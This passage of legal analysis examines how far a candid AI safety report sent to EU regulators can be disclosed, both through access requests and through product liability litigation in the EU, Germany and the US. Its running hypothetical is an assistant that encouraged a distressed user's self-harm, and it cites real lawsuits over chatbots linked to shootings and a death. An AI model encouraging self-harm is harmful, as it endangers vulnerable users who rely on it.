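New York has similar rules in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it exempts from the state's freedom of information law both incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and requires an annual anonymized summary from 2028. The act's text on the State Senate website extends the exemption to reports that the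 state passes to other government bodies. But if a report reached a federal agency, federal law would determine whether the public could see it, and the developer would again have to rely on Exemption 4.

These state exemptions block requests for the government's copy, and don't by themselves stop a court from ordering discovery of the developer's.

### Where the sample report is most exposed

The table below is ordered roughly from most to least exposed. It assumes that the authority holds the passages, that Article 78 leaves EU countries free to apply their own access laws and, except where stated, that no investigation is under way. Details of how the weights are secured would stay secret everywhere, as would the planned fix while it was new.

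| Who holds the copy | Bare test figures | Frank view of the cause | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch authority | Probably released | Mostly withheld | Whether the passage reveals how the company works |
| European Commission, no investigation | Probably released, if it examines the report | Mostly withheld | Whether a general presumption applies |
| Swedish authority | Uncertain | Mostly withheld, or released with restrictions | Harm to the developer or to cooperation with the EU |
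| German authority | Uncertain | Mostly withheld | The developer's consent, and what counts as confidential |
| UK AI Security Institute | Uncertain | Probably withheld | Whether the developer supplied it in confidence |
| European Commission, open case | Probably withheld | Probably withheld | The presumption for investigation files |
| US federal agency | Probably withheld | Probably withheld | Whether the developer kept it private |
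| California, or New York from 2027 (incident reports) | Withheld | Withheld | Nothing, because the exemption is automatic |

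## What must a developer hand over to an injured person in an EU court?

An injured user who sues the developer can probably get the useful parts of the sample report, including some that the Commission would withhold from a journalist. The main legal basis is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. No court has applied its rules on evidence yet, so the best guides are rulings in competition cases, where similar rules already exist.

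### Who can sue, and for what harm

Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software, including AI systems, now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

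Only people can claim, not companies, although an heir, an insurer that has paid out or a consumer group may be able to bring the claim for them. The directive covers:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

The serious injury in the sample case is clearly covered. Psychological harm is covered only if it affects a person's general health and could require treatment, so a user whom the assistant merely upset would have no claim.

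Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't on their own give someone a claim under the directive, so an investor who lost money on a developer's shares can't use it. Because Hugging Face is a company, it can't use the directive either to find out what OpenAI told the Commission about the summer's intrusion.

### Is a general-purpose model a product or a component?

The sample assistant is an easy case, because one company built both the assistant and the model it runs on. The law is less clear when a developer supplies only the model. The directive covers software because software can cause damage when it runs, and so can a model. But a developer could argue that the directive mentions only AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. It could also argue that a model's weights are just information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

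A model can also be a component of someone else's product. Components include intangible items, as well as digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If a toy company builds a talking toy on the developer's model, and a defect in the model makes the toy dangerous, an injured child could claim full compensation from either company.

The directive's disclosure rule applies only to the parties to the lawsuit. The toy company has probably never seen the Model Report, so the child's lawyers should sue the developer as well. If the developer's Irish subsidiary offers the assistant in Europe but its American parent wrote the report, the subsidiary might say that it can't produce the document. The directive doesn't explain when a document is "at the defendant's disposal", so it would be safer to sue the parent too.

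A claimant may also be able to sue a foreign developer's representative in the EU, because the directive makes a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative liable alongside the manufacturer. The AI Act generally requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable for the model's defects, but the model's makers are not, and the disclosure rule doesn't cover their documents.

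### What about models already on sale?

The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It's unclear whether it also covers products that reach the market on that day, because its preamble excludes only earlier ones. Germany's bill applies the new rules from the 9th. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no rule on disclosure and doesn't clearly cover software.

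For physical goods, it is fairly simple to tell whether the new rules apply, because EU product law usually looks at each item separately. A car sold in January 2027 comes under the new rules even if the model launched years earlier. An assistant that runs in the cloud has no separate copies that can each be given a date. Its developer would say that it reached the market once, at launch. A user who signed up in 2027 might reply that the developer supplied it to them only then.

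An upgrade can also bring an older assistant under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. If no product safety law defines a substantial modification, a change must meet two conditions to count as one. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The retraining in the sample report probably wouldn't meet the second condition, since it is meant to make the assistant safer. Replacing the underlying model with a much more capable one might meet both.

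Under the first condition, a developer that described a future upgrade in its original risk assessment could argue that it had foreseen the change and that the old law still applies. Its Model Report, which outlines six months of planned development, might help to prove that it had foreseen the change.

The rest of this section assumes that the developer releases the sample assistant in 2027.

### How a claimant gets an order

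Article 9 of the directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant meets certain conditions. The claimant must already have sued, because the directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law. This is a serious obstacle in Germany, where the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, so the user would have to risk paying the developer's costs before seeing its documents.

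Some other countries give broader access to evidence. A French judge can order a company to produce evidence before a lawsuit if the applicant has a legitimate reason. Dutch law gives people a right to inspect relevant documents, even before a lawsuit or when someone outside the case holds them. Ireland, where several American developers have subsidiaries, has broad discovery that can also cover companies outside the case.

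The claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill to implement the directive, explains that this should usually mean setting out a coherent case, with concrete signs that make it reasonably probable. The government took this standard from a 2023 competition ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

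The user could meet this requirement with medical records and the conversation in which the assistant encouraged self-harm. A user who no longer has the conversation can ask the developer for a copy under data protection law. A public warning from the AI Office or test figures that a journalist had obtained through an access request would also help.

**Relevant evidence.** The developer has to disclose only relevant evidence at its disposal. This can include new documents that the developer can create by compiling or classifying what it already has. The Court of Justice reached the same conclusion in *PACCAR* (2022), a competition case in which truck buyers wanted information from the manufacturers. The user could therefore ask for a table of the assistant's failures in each version, but probably couldn't make the developer run new tests.

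An injured person can obtain only evidence that the developer still has. Claims under the directive can usually be brought for ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep incident documentation for only five years. A developer that routinely deletes this documentation after five years could comply with the Code and have none left to disclose when a later claim is brought.

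The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and prevent general searches through a company's files. National law decides how precisely the claimant has to describe the evidence. The Code helps claimants do this because it is public and lists what a Model Report must contain. A user who has never seen the report can still ask for its test results on self-harm and the information needed to understand them.

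The court must also consider other people's interests. If the test conversations came from real users, the developer might have to remove details that identify them. Outside evaluators might object to the release of their test methods.

A judge can require the developer to present evidence so that it is easy to find and understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This could prevent a developer from handing over millions of lines of raw data and leaving the user to find the three failures.

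The developer can ask for evidence too, if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence. It might want the user's medical history, or conversations with other chatbots around the time of the injury.

If the developer doesn't disclose what it must, the court presumes that the assistant was defective, although the developer can still try to prove otherwise. Any other penalties depend on national law.

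### Does it matter that the developer sent the document to a regulator?

Article 9 has no exception for documents that a company has sent to a regulator, and Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't create one, so the court can order the developer to produce its own copy of the sample report. (Competition law does prevent claimants from obtaining some documents.) An EU country probably couldn't add such an exception by itself, since the directive generally forbids national rules that give claimants more or less protection than it does.

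The developer could still argue that it wrote the report in confidence, and that companies will tell the AI Office less if claimants can read their reports. The directive requires the court to consider confidential information when it decides what is proportionate, so this argument might limit an order. It is less likely to prevent one, because the judge can often protect the information by restricting who reads it.

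The developer might do better to argue that the report is unnecessary. It could offer the user the 1,000 test conversations without its engineers' comments. The user would reply that the conversations show how often the assistant failed, but only the engineers can explain why. The user's argument seems stronger, especially if the user can't afford an expert to study the model.

Documents that contain legal advice have better protection, because the directive specifically mentions legal professional privilege as a reason for confidentiality. A lawyer's memo about the injury might qualify, but the sample report wouldn't, since the developer wrote it for the AI Office.

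The regulator's copy is harder to get through a court. The directive leaves disclosure by parties outside the case, including public authorities, to national law. A national court can also ask the Commission for help, because EU institutions must cooperate with national courts. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fraud at a fish auction wanted reports by EU inspectors. The Court of Justice ordered the Commission to hand them over unless it could show that this would interfere with the EU's functioning and independence. That was a criminal investigation, and a judge in a civil case would have less reason to ask the Commission for a report that the developer also has.

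### How a court can keep the report confidential

A trade secret in the report doesn't by itself prevent disclosure. The directive requires that national courts be able to protect trade secrets during and after the case, for example by limiting who can read a document or attend a hearing, or by releasing only a redacted version. The judge must balance the developer's interest in secrecy against the user's right to a fair trial.

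Germany's bill borrows its confidentiality measures from the country's trade secrets law. The court can classify information as confidential if it might be a trade secret, so the developer doesn't have to prove that it is one. The parties, their lawyers and anyone else with access to the documents generally may not use or disclose the information outside the case, even after it ends. The court can fine someone who breaks this rule up to €100,000 or detain them for up to six months. Outsiders who are allowed to inspect the court's file receive a redacted copy.

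The court can also limit access to the documents and hearings to a few reliable people if secrecy matters more than the parties' right to be heard. But at least one person from each side must have access, in addition to the lawyers, so the injured user can read the report themselves. By contrast, when the Commission investigates a company under the AI Act, some documents go only to that company's outside lawyers.

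These protections matter most for the details of how the developer trained the assistant. It's less clear whether they should cover the bare test figures, which probably aren't a trade secret. A cautious German judge might still classify the figures as confidential at first, because information only has to be a possible trade secret to be classified. The user could then rely on the figures in court but couldn't give them to a newspaper, unless the court later ruled that they weren't a trade secret or they became public some other way.

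The restrictions would also prevent a second injured user from getting the report from the first, so they would have to apply for their own order. They might still learn about the hazard from the judgment in the first case, because the directive requires countries to publish final product liability judgments by their appeal courts and highest courts, and requires the Commission to collect them in a public database. If the developer settled the first case, there would be no such judgment.

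### Germany's new law

Section 19 of the German bill follows Article 9 closely, and Section 20 contains the presumptions that help claimants. German courts could already order some disclosure, and German law has similar rules for competition, copyright and patent cases. The German government acknowledges that Section 19 goes further in some respects than the general rules of civil procedure.

Industry groups objected to the disclosure rules. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, criticized the justice ministry's first draft because it lacked procedural safeguards that EU law would have allowed (DIHK (2025)). In March 2026, it opened its comments on the government's bill by calling for "procedural fairness" to be preserved in Sections 19 and 20 (DIHK, *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). Parliament's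 legal affairs committee held a public hearing on the bill in April 2026.

DIHK has a point that national law can include safeguards, since each country can decide how specific a disclosure request must be. But the directive already requires judges to weigh necessity, proportionality and trade secrets, and Germany couldn't have removed the duty to disclose.

Others were more concerned about who would have to pay. The BDI, the main federation of German industry, welcomed the decision not to add stricter national rules but objected to the wider scope, including software, in its lobbying entry *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, drew attention to the burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*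 (2026).

The government expected disclosure to cost companies very little, about €26,000 a year for the whole country. It calculated this as follows:

1. German courts handle roughly 10,000 product liability cases a year.
2. Claimants will ask for disclosure in about 10% of them, or 1,000 cases.
3. Each request will take a company 40 minutes, at an average labor cost of €38.60 an hour.

That comes to less than €26 per case. This may be reasonable for a company that has to find one inspection certificate for a kettle, but it isn't realistic for an AI developer, which would have to find the relevant tests, check them for trade secrets and other people's data, and probably argue with the user's lawyers about what to black out. The calculation also excludes fees for outside lawyers. A developer could therefore reasonably cite its real costs when it argues that a request is disproportionate.

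Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed the law on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The legal affairs committee had issued a recommendation on the bill before the vote (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The directive sets the core of Sections 19 and 20, so parliament had little freedom to change it.

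### What if a country is late?

Austria will almost certainly miss the 9 December deadline. Januschewsky reports that public consultation on the Austrian draft ended on 12 November, and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The number of other late countries will become clearer after the deadline, when countries have to notify the Commission of their laws.

An injured person could lose the right to see the report if their country is late in putting the directive into national law. Until then, a directive doesn't normally impose duties on a private company, so an Austrian user couldn't rely directly on Article 9 against the developer. Austrian judges would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they couldn't invent a power that their law doesn't give them. The user might be able to claim compensation from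 the Austrian state for the delay, but that would mean another lawsuit.

### The sample report in court

Suppose that the injured user sues the developer in Germany. The user presents the conversation and medical records, and asks for the sample report, the later analysis of the root cause, and all the engineers' emails about the assistant. If the court applies Section 19 as the government proposed it, the result would probably look like this:

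| Evidence | Developer's best objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Test figures | The test used unusually difficult conversations | Disclosed, and the developer can explain the test |
| Security of the weights | It has nothing to do with the injury | Withheld |
| Frank view of the cause | The test results are enough | Disclosed, with restrictions on training details |
| Planned fix | A later improvement doesn't prove a defect | Uncertain, and restricted if disclosed |
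| Root cause analysis | Some of it is legal advice | Disclosed, except for any legal advice |
| All the engineers' emails | The request is too broad | Only emails about self-harm or the assistant's agreeableness |

The hardest argument would probably be over the engineers' frank view of the cause. The developer could say that its engineers' opinions before release are irrelevant because the user doesn't have to prove that it was careless. But the user does have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the engineers' explanation bears on both. A judge could black out a sentence that showed only who knew about the problem, but that information would be hard to separate from the explanation.

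The planned fix is less clearly relevant, because under the directive an update doesn't by itself show that the previous version was defective. But the user could argue that the plan describes what was wrong with the version they used. A judge might order the developer to disclose that description but not the new training method.

The root cause analysis may be the most valuable document, because it concerns this user's injury and the developer wrote it with access to the actual conversation. An access request for it would probably fail while an investigation is open. The investigation doesn't give the developer a similar reason to withhold its own copy in court, although the judge might consider the AI Office's interests.

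### Claims outside the directive

The directive leaves other national claims intact. In Germany, the user can also sue for negligence under the Civil Code, and what the developer knew before release would matter much more to that claim. If the user brings both claims in one lawsuit, the judge will already have any evidence the developer disclosed for the product liability claim. A claimant who can sue only for negligence can't use Section 19 and has to rely on the weaker general disclosure rules.

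This affects everyone the directive leaves out. A company hacked by an AI model could sue under national law for damage to its business, if it can show fault. A freelancer who lost work files would be in the same position, because the directive covers only data that isn't used for work.

Injured users may also be able to get evidence through a group claim. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, including over defective products and breaches of the AI Act. If the organisation has presented the evidence reasonably available to it, the court can order the defendant or a third party to disclose further evidence. Article 9 allows such orders only against the parties, so a group claim might help users obtain an outside evaluator's work. National procedure and confidentiality rules still apply.

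### The AI Liability Directive

The EU nearly had a second disclosure rule designed for AI. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over AI under national negligence law. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. The proposal went further than Article 9 in several ways:

- A person could have applied before filing a lawsuit, if the company had already refused to provide the evidence.
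- The court could have ordered disclosure from a provider or user of the system that wasn't the defendant, once the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.
- Companies could have used the rule as well as individuals, and for any harm that national negligence law covered.

Under the proposal, a court would have presumed that a defendant that disobeyed an order had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

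The withdrawal probably makes little difference to the injured user in the sample case, because an ordinary chat assistant isn't usually a high-risk system. It matters more to people treated unfairly by a bank's or employer's AI system. They can't use the Product Liability Directive, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage, and they now have no special right to the provider's documents under EU liability law.

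Members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability directive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which don't apply yet.

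Kokalari's argument doesn't fully answer the other two, because the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer but doesn't compensate anyone the developer harms. The revised Product Liability Directive is a better answer because it already gives injured people a claim and access to evidence. But the directive doesn't make a developer liable for accidents while testing a model that it hasn't yet put on the market or into service, which could exclude incidents like the summer's intrusions. Van Sparrentak's proposal could cover those accidents, but only the Commission can formally propose such a law.

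## Does a candid report make a developer more likely to lose in court?

A candid report probably hurts a developer less than its lawyers fear if the user claims under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive. When a court orders the developer to hand over the sample report, it decides only that the report is relevant. How much the report then hurts the developer depends on what the user has to prove. Under the directive, the user has to prove the injury, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless or knew of the defect.

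Suppose two companies sell identical assistants. One ran the 1,000 test conversations and told the AI Office about the three failures, while its rival never tested for self-harm. If both assistants injure someone in the same way, they are equally defective, and the tester's knowledge doesn't worsen its legal position. But the person suing the tester can obtain evidence about the product that the person suing the rival must find elsewhere.

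### What the report adds to the user's case

When courts decide whether the assistant is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, Article 7 requires them to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, including misuse that isn't unreasonable. If the developer argued that nobody should treat a general assistant as a crisis counsellor, the sample report would undermine that argument, because the developer tested the assistant on distressed users and so evidently expected some. But a judge could easily conclude without the report that such users were to be expected.

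The test figures don't prove a defect, because the directive sets no acceptable failure rate. The developer could say that its assistant behaved well in 997 of 1,000 difficult conversations, and the user could reply that the same rate would mean about 300 failures in 100,000 such conversations. Warning users wouldn't be enough to clear the developer, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior also remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

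**When "likely" is enough.** Under Article 10(4), a user who faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its link to the injury, for example because the technology is complex, has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The user must argue that these difficulties exist but doesn't have to prove them. *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Schmidt-Kessel, 2026), an expert opinion for the German parliament, cites the legal scholar Wagner, who thinks a likely causal link means a probability above 50%.

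The sample report would help the user meet this lower standard. The figures make it more likely that the product was defective, and the engineers' frank view of the cause suggests that the harmful conversation wasn't a freak event. Neither passage shows that the conversation injured the user, who was already in distress. Article 10(3) might help the user prove this, because courts must presume that the defect caused the injury if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes. Judges should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, so the developer's reports on other serious incidents could hurt its defense more than the sample report would.

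Under Article 10(4), the user must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The German government's explanation of its bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4297*) calls the rule a lower standard of proof. *Product Risks Today* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, goes too far in describing it as in practice a reversal of the burden of proof.

Some users may not need the report, because courts must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes. A user who saved the conversation could argue that an assistant encouraging self-harm is just as obvious a malfunction, though no court has decided this yet.

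### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

Article 11(1)(e) excuses a developer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, not what the developer knew. A developer that never tested therefore can't plead ignorance of a problem that a competent tester could have found. Publicly known methods are enough to test an assistant on conversations about self-harm, so this defence would probably fail with or without the sample report.

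Candor could hurt the developer's case more if the hazard was new to science. Suppose the developer's unpublished research reveals a kind of failure that nobody outside the company knows how to detect. Without a record of that research, the developer could plausibly argue that the defect was impossible to discover, but if the record is in evidence, it would have to argue that its own discovery wasn't "accessible" knowledge. The wording of recital 52 doesn't rule out that argument, but a judge may be unsympathetic to a company that claims nobody could have discovered a defect it found itself.

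The defence also weakens over time. Under the directive, a developer that can still update its assistant keeps control of it, and the defence must hold for the whole period of control. The Bundestag paper concludes that such a manufacturer must follow the science and fix defects that become discoverable later. If the manufacturer still has control when the injury happens, courts judge the product by the safety standards of that date. The developer of an assistant that runs in the cloud will nearly always still have control then.

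### What silence costs in court

Under Article 10(2)(a) of the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the developer withholds evidence from the court. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide that Freshfields also wrote, predicts that defendants will have to obey disclosure orders or risk losing. The directive doesn't penalize a developer merely for telling the AI Office too little.

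Schmidt-Kessel notes that the presumption doesn't expressly cover the causal link, so the user would still have to prove it. Article 10(2)(a) refers only to the basic duty to disclose in Article 9(1), and the rule on clear presentation is in Article 9(6). The text therefore doesn't support Freshfields' suggestion that a developer could also trigger the presumption by presenting evidence in a form that is hard to understand.

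The presumption applies to a developer that hides a document recording its engineers' view of the cause, but not to one whose engineers only discussed the cause aloud. A court can make the developer compile data it already has, but probably can't make it write down an opinion. If the developer leaves the engineers' frank view out of the Model Report but keeps it in emails, the user may obtain the emails and ask why the developer didn't tell the AI Office about the problem.

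Telling the AI Office everything doesn't give a developer a defence. Article 11(1)(d) excuses a defect only if obeying the law caused it, so the developer can't escape liability by showing that it reported the three failures and the AI Office didn't object.

### Is a missing report a breach of a safety requirement?

Under Article 10(2)(b), courts presume a defect if the user shows that the product breaks a mandatory product safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm suffered. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, but Schmidt-Kessel thinks this will hardly help, because breaking such a requirement already makes the product defective under Article 7. The presumption would therefore give developers a strong reason to be candid if it applied when they fail to report hazards.

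Law firms disagree about which breaches of the AI Act trigger the presumption. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform Key Impacts for Tech Companies* states that breaching the Act's applicable mandatory safety requirements does, and Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* says that breaching its safety obligations can. Freshfields separates rules about the product, such as those on robustness and cybersecurity, from duties about company processes, such as documentation and monitoring. It doubts that breaching the process duties triggers the presumption, but leaves the question to the courts. It undercuts this distinction by listing risk management as a process duty and later giving a risk management failure as an example of a breach that triggers the presumption.

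The narrower reading fits the directive better. Article 10(2)(b) applies when the *product* breaks a requirement, and a missing paragraph in a Model Report isn't a feature of the assistant. The best argument for a wider reading is that recital 46 includes products that lack a legally required means of logging how they operate, so a rule about keeping records can be a safety requirement. But a logging function is part of the product, unlike a Model Report.

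The user would also have to show that the requirement was mandatory, but the Code of Practice is voluntary. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety test for AI agents, notes that following the Code creates no legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Breaking a promise in the Code doesn't prove a breach of the Act either, so the user would have to show that the developer failed in its duties under Article 55 itself.

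The requirement must also protect against the kind of harm the user suffered. The Commission's list of systemic risks doesn't mention self-harm, so the duty to assess those risks fits the sample case badly. The duty to report serious incidents fits better, because it covers deaths and serious harm to health. If the developer had concealed an earlier injury, the user could argue that the AI Office lost its chance to prevent the next one. Even then, a reporting failure alone probably won't trigger the presumption, so the user would do better to argue that the developer failed to make the assistant safer.

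If a candid report prompted the AI Office to issue a warning, a court would have to consider that warning, because Article 7 requires courts to consider a regulator's safety interventions as well as a company's own recalls. But under recital 34, an intervention doesn't by itself create a presumption of defectiveness.

### Why candor is riskier in a negligence claim

What the developer knew matters much more if the user also sues for negligence, because that claim succeeds only if the developer was at fault.

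| Passage in the sample report | Claim under the directive | Negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test figures | Evidence of a defect and of foreseeable use | Also evidence that the developer knew of the danger |
| Security of the weights | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Frank view of the cause | Evidence of a defect, and some help with causation | Evidence that the developer understood the danger and released the assistant anyway |
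| Planned fix | Weak evidence, since an update doesn't by itself prove an earlier defect | Evidence that the developer knew of a precaution and postponed it |

Under the European Commission's withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive, a breach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have helped to ease the burden of proof on negligence claimants. Without the directive, claimants depend more on documents in which developers describe what they knew.

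### The choice as a formula

A developer that cares only about its own costs could decide whether to tell the AI Office about a hazard by comparing what it expects to lose either way. Candor costs more than silence when:

**(1 − q) · d · L > r · F + q · K**

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Damages if the developer loses the lawsuit | €50 million |
| d | Added chance of losing if the claimant has the report | 0.3 |
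| q | Chance that the facts surface even if the developer stays silent | 0.6 or 0.1 |
| r | Chance that the regulator detects the omission | 0.2 |
| F | Fine for the omission | €15 million |
| K | Extra loss if the concealment emerges, such as a more expensive settlement | €10 million |

If the developer is candid and the claimant obtains the report, the developer's expected damages rise by d · L, or €15 million. If the developer stays silent, the claimant may still learn the same facts from an email, a whistleblower or an expert's tests, so the developer faces that cost with probability q. The left side of the formula is therefore what the developer saves by staying silent, and the right side is what it risks paying as a result, through a possible fine and the consequences of exposure.

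| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence saves | 0.4 × 0.3 × 50 = €6 million | 0.9 × 0.3 × 50 = €13.5 million |
| Silence adds | 0.2 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = €9 million | 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = €4 million |
| Cheaper choice | Candor | Silence |

With these figures, the two choices cost the same when q is 0.48, so a developer that thinks the facts are more likely than not to surface should tell the AI Office.

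The result also depends on d, which no-fault liability tends to reduce. If the user has a record of the harmful conversation and could probably win with it alone, the report might raise the developer's chance of losing by only 0.1. Even at q = 0.1, silence would then save the developer €4.5 million and cost it €4 million, so the two amounts would nearly cancel out.

The fine matters only if the law required the developer to disclose the omitted passage. It's unclear whether the Code requires the engineers' frank view of the cause before release. If it doesn't, F is zero for that passage. The comparison then favors silence by €13.5 million to €1 million at q = 0.1, and even at q = 0.6 the two sides are equal at €6 million. Candor here means going beyond the legal minimum, so the threat of a fine does little to encourage it.

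### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes exactly one lawsuit. With ten identical claims and everything else unchanged, silence at q = 0.6 would save the developer €60 million and add only €9 million to its costs. But each new claimant can ask for evidence, which makes the facts more likely to surface. It is also possible that nobody will sue. If the chance of a lawsuit is only one in ten, the €13.5 million saving at q = 0.1 shrinks to €1.35 million, less than the expected fine of €3 million.

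The formula also treats the claimant's and the regulator's chances of finding the facts as separate, but a lawsuit that exposes a hidden hazard will often alert the AI Office too, unless the court keeps the evidence confidential. If r rises to 0.6 along with q, silence adds €15 million instead of €9 million.

Concern for its reputation could lead a developer either to report a hazard or to hide it. Customers may leave when they learn about a hazard, but they may be angrier if they learn that the developer hid it. The developer also has to deal with the AI Office for years, and officials who catch it hiding one hazard will probably question its later reports more closely.

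Candor can also reduce the number of injuries, for instance if the AI Office presses the developer to retrain the assistant sooner. The formula leaves this out because it treats L as fixed. It also ignores any harm to users that the developer never has to pay for, so it can show what is cheapest for the developer but not what is best for the public.

The formula's most serious omission is the effect on what developers write down. It treats q as fixed, but a developer can lower it by telling engineers to discuss hazards only by telephone, or by not running the test at all. The AI Office then learns less, and the engineers lose the records they need to fix the problem. The directive gives a developer only limited protection for this kind of ignorance. The defence in Article 11 depends on what anyone could have discovered, and a lack of documents may help the user argue that proof is excessively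 difficult. But the user would still have to show that a defect was likely, without the test figures that a more careful developer would have recorded.

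## Can litigants in the United States obtain what was said to regulators?

An American user who sues the developer can probably get the test results and internal emails behind the sample report, and has a fair chance of getting the report itself. The main obstacle is that the Commission might ask the American judge to respect EU secrecy.

American courts matter for a document filed in Brussels because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California and probably keep copies of such documents there. The harm can happen in another country. For example, lawsuits in California concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, by someone who had used ChatGPT.

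### How discovery works

In federal courts, each side can demand any relevant document from the other, unless it is privileged or the demand is out of proportion to the case. Lawyers exchange these demands directly, and a judge normally steps in only when they disagree. Lawyers can also question the developer's engineers under oath before the trial. The rules set no geographical limits, according to Shearman and Sterling's *Antitrust Discovery and International Comity* (2018), so a developer couldn't protect its report to a regulator by moving it to an office in Dublin. State courts, where many lawsuits against AI developers begin, have their own rules, which are also broad.

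In the United States, a user who sues a developer can generally seek documents from it after alleging facts that would justify the claim, without first presenting evidence as Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive would require. However, the developer will often ask the judge to dismiss the case before it has to hand over much.

The report could also cost the developer more than it would in Europe. California juries can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish, on top of compensation if clear and convincing evidence shows that the defendant consciously disregarded people's safety. The engineers' frank view of the cause could help the user prove this, as it would help with a negligence claim in Europe.

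Disclosure matters even more in class actions, because one person can sue on behalf of thousands, who all benefit from the documents that person obtains. But class actions suit investors and customers better than injured people, whose injuries and circumstances differ.

Litigants in chatbot cases already dispute what developers knew. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a lawsuit over a 2025 university shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A report to a regulator might show that a developer knew its assistant tended to go along with such plans, though it wouldn't show that the developer knew what a particular user planned.

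### When sealed documents become public

The judge usually approves a protective order early in the case. Each side can then mark documents as confidential, and the other side may use them only for the lawsuit. The order may allow only outside lawyers and experts to read the most sensitive documents, such as those describing how the developer trained the assistant.

This secrecy is harder to keep once a party files a document with the court to support an argument. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states required "compelling reasons" to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide the case. A trade secret can qualify. Embarrassment or the risk of more lawsuits isn't enough by itself, and the EU courts told cartel members something similar.

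At trial, lawyers present their evidence in open court. A judge can still black out a trade secret, but the test figures and a general statement of the cause would almost certainly become public. German courts, by contrast, can forbid the user to disclose confidential evidence even after the case ends.

The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to keep the gunman's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed. The ruling concerned a user's conversations, so it gives little indication of how a judge would treat a company's safety analysis.

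Most lawsuits settle before trial. Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, agreed to settle in January 2026. When a case settles, documents the parties exchanged but never filed with the court normally stay private.

### What American judges did with submissions to the Commission

No American court appears to have ruled on a Model Report yet. The best guide is a series of lawsuits by customers and competitors of suspected cartel members, who sought what the companies had told the European Commission. Two law firms give useful surveys from opposite sides. *U.S. Discovery of European Union and U.S. Leniency Applications* (Miller, Nordlander and Owens, 2010) was written by lawyers at the firm that represented the Commission in one of the cases, and *The role of comity in antitrust discovery* comes from Hausfeld, which represents claimants.

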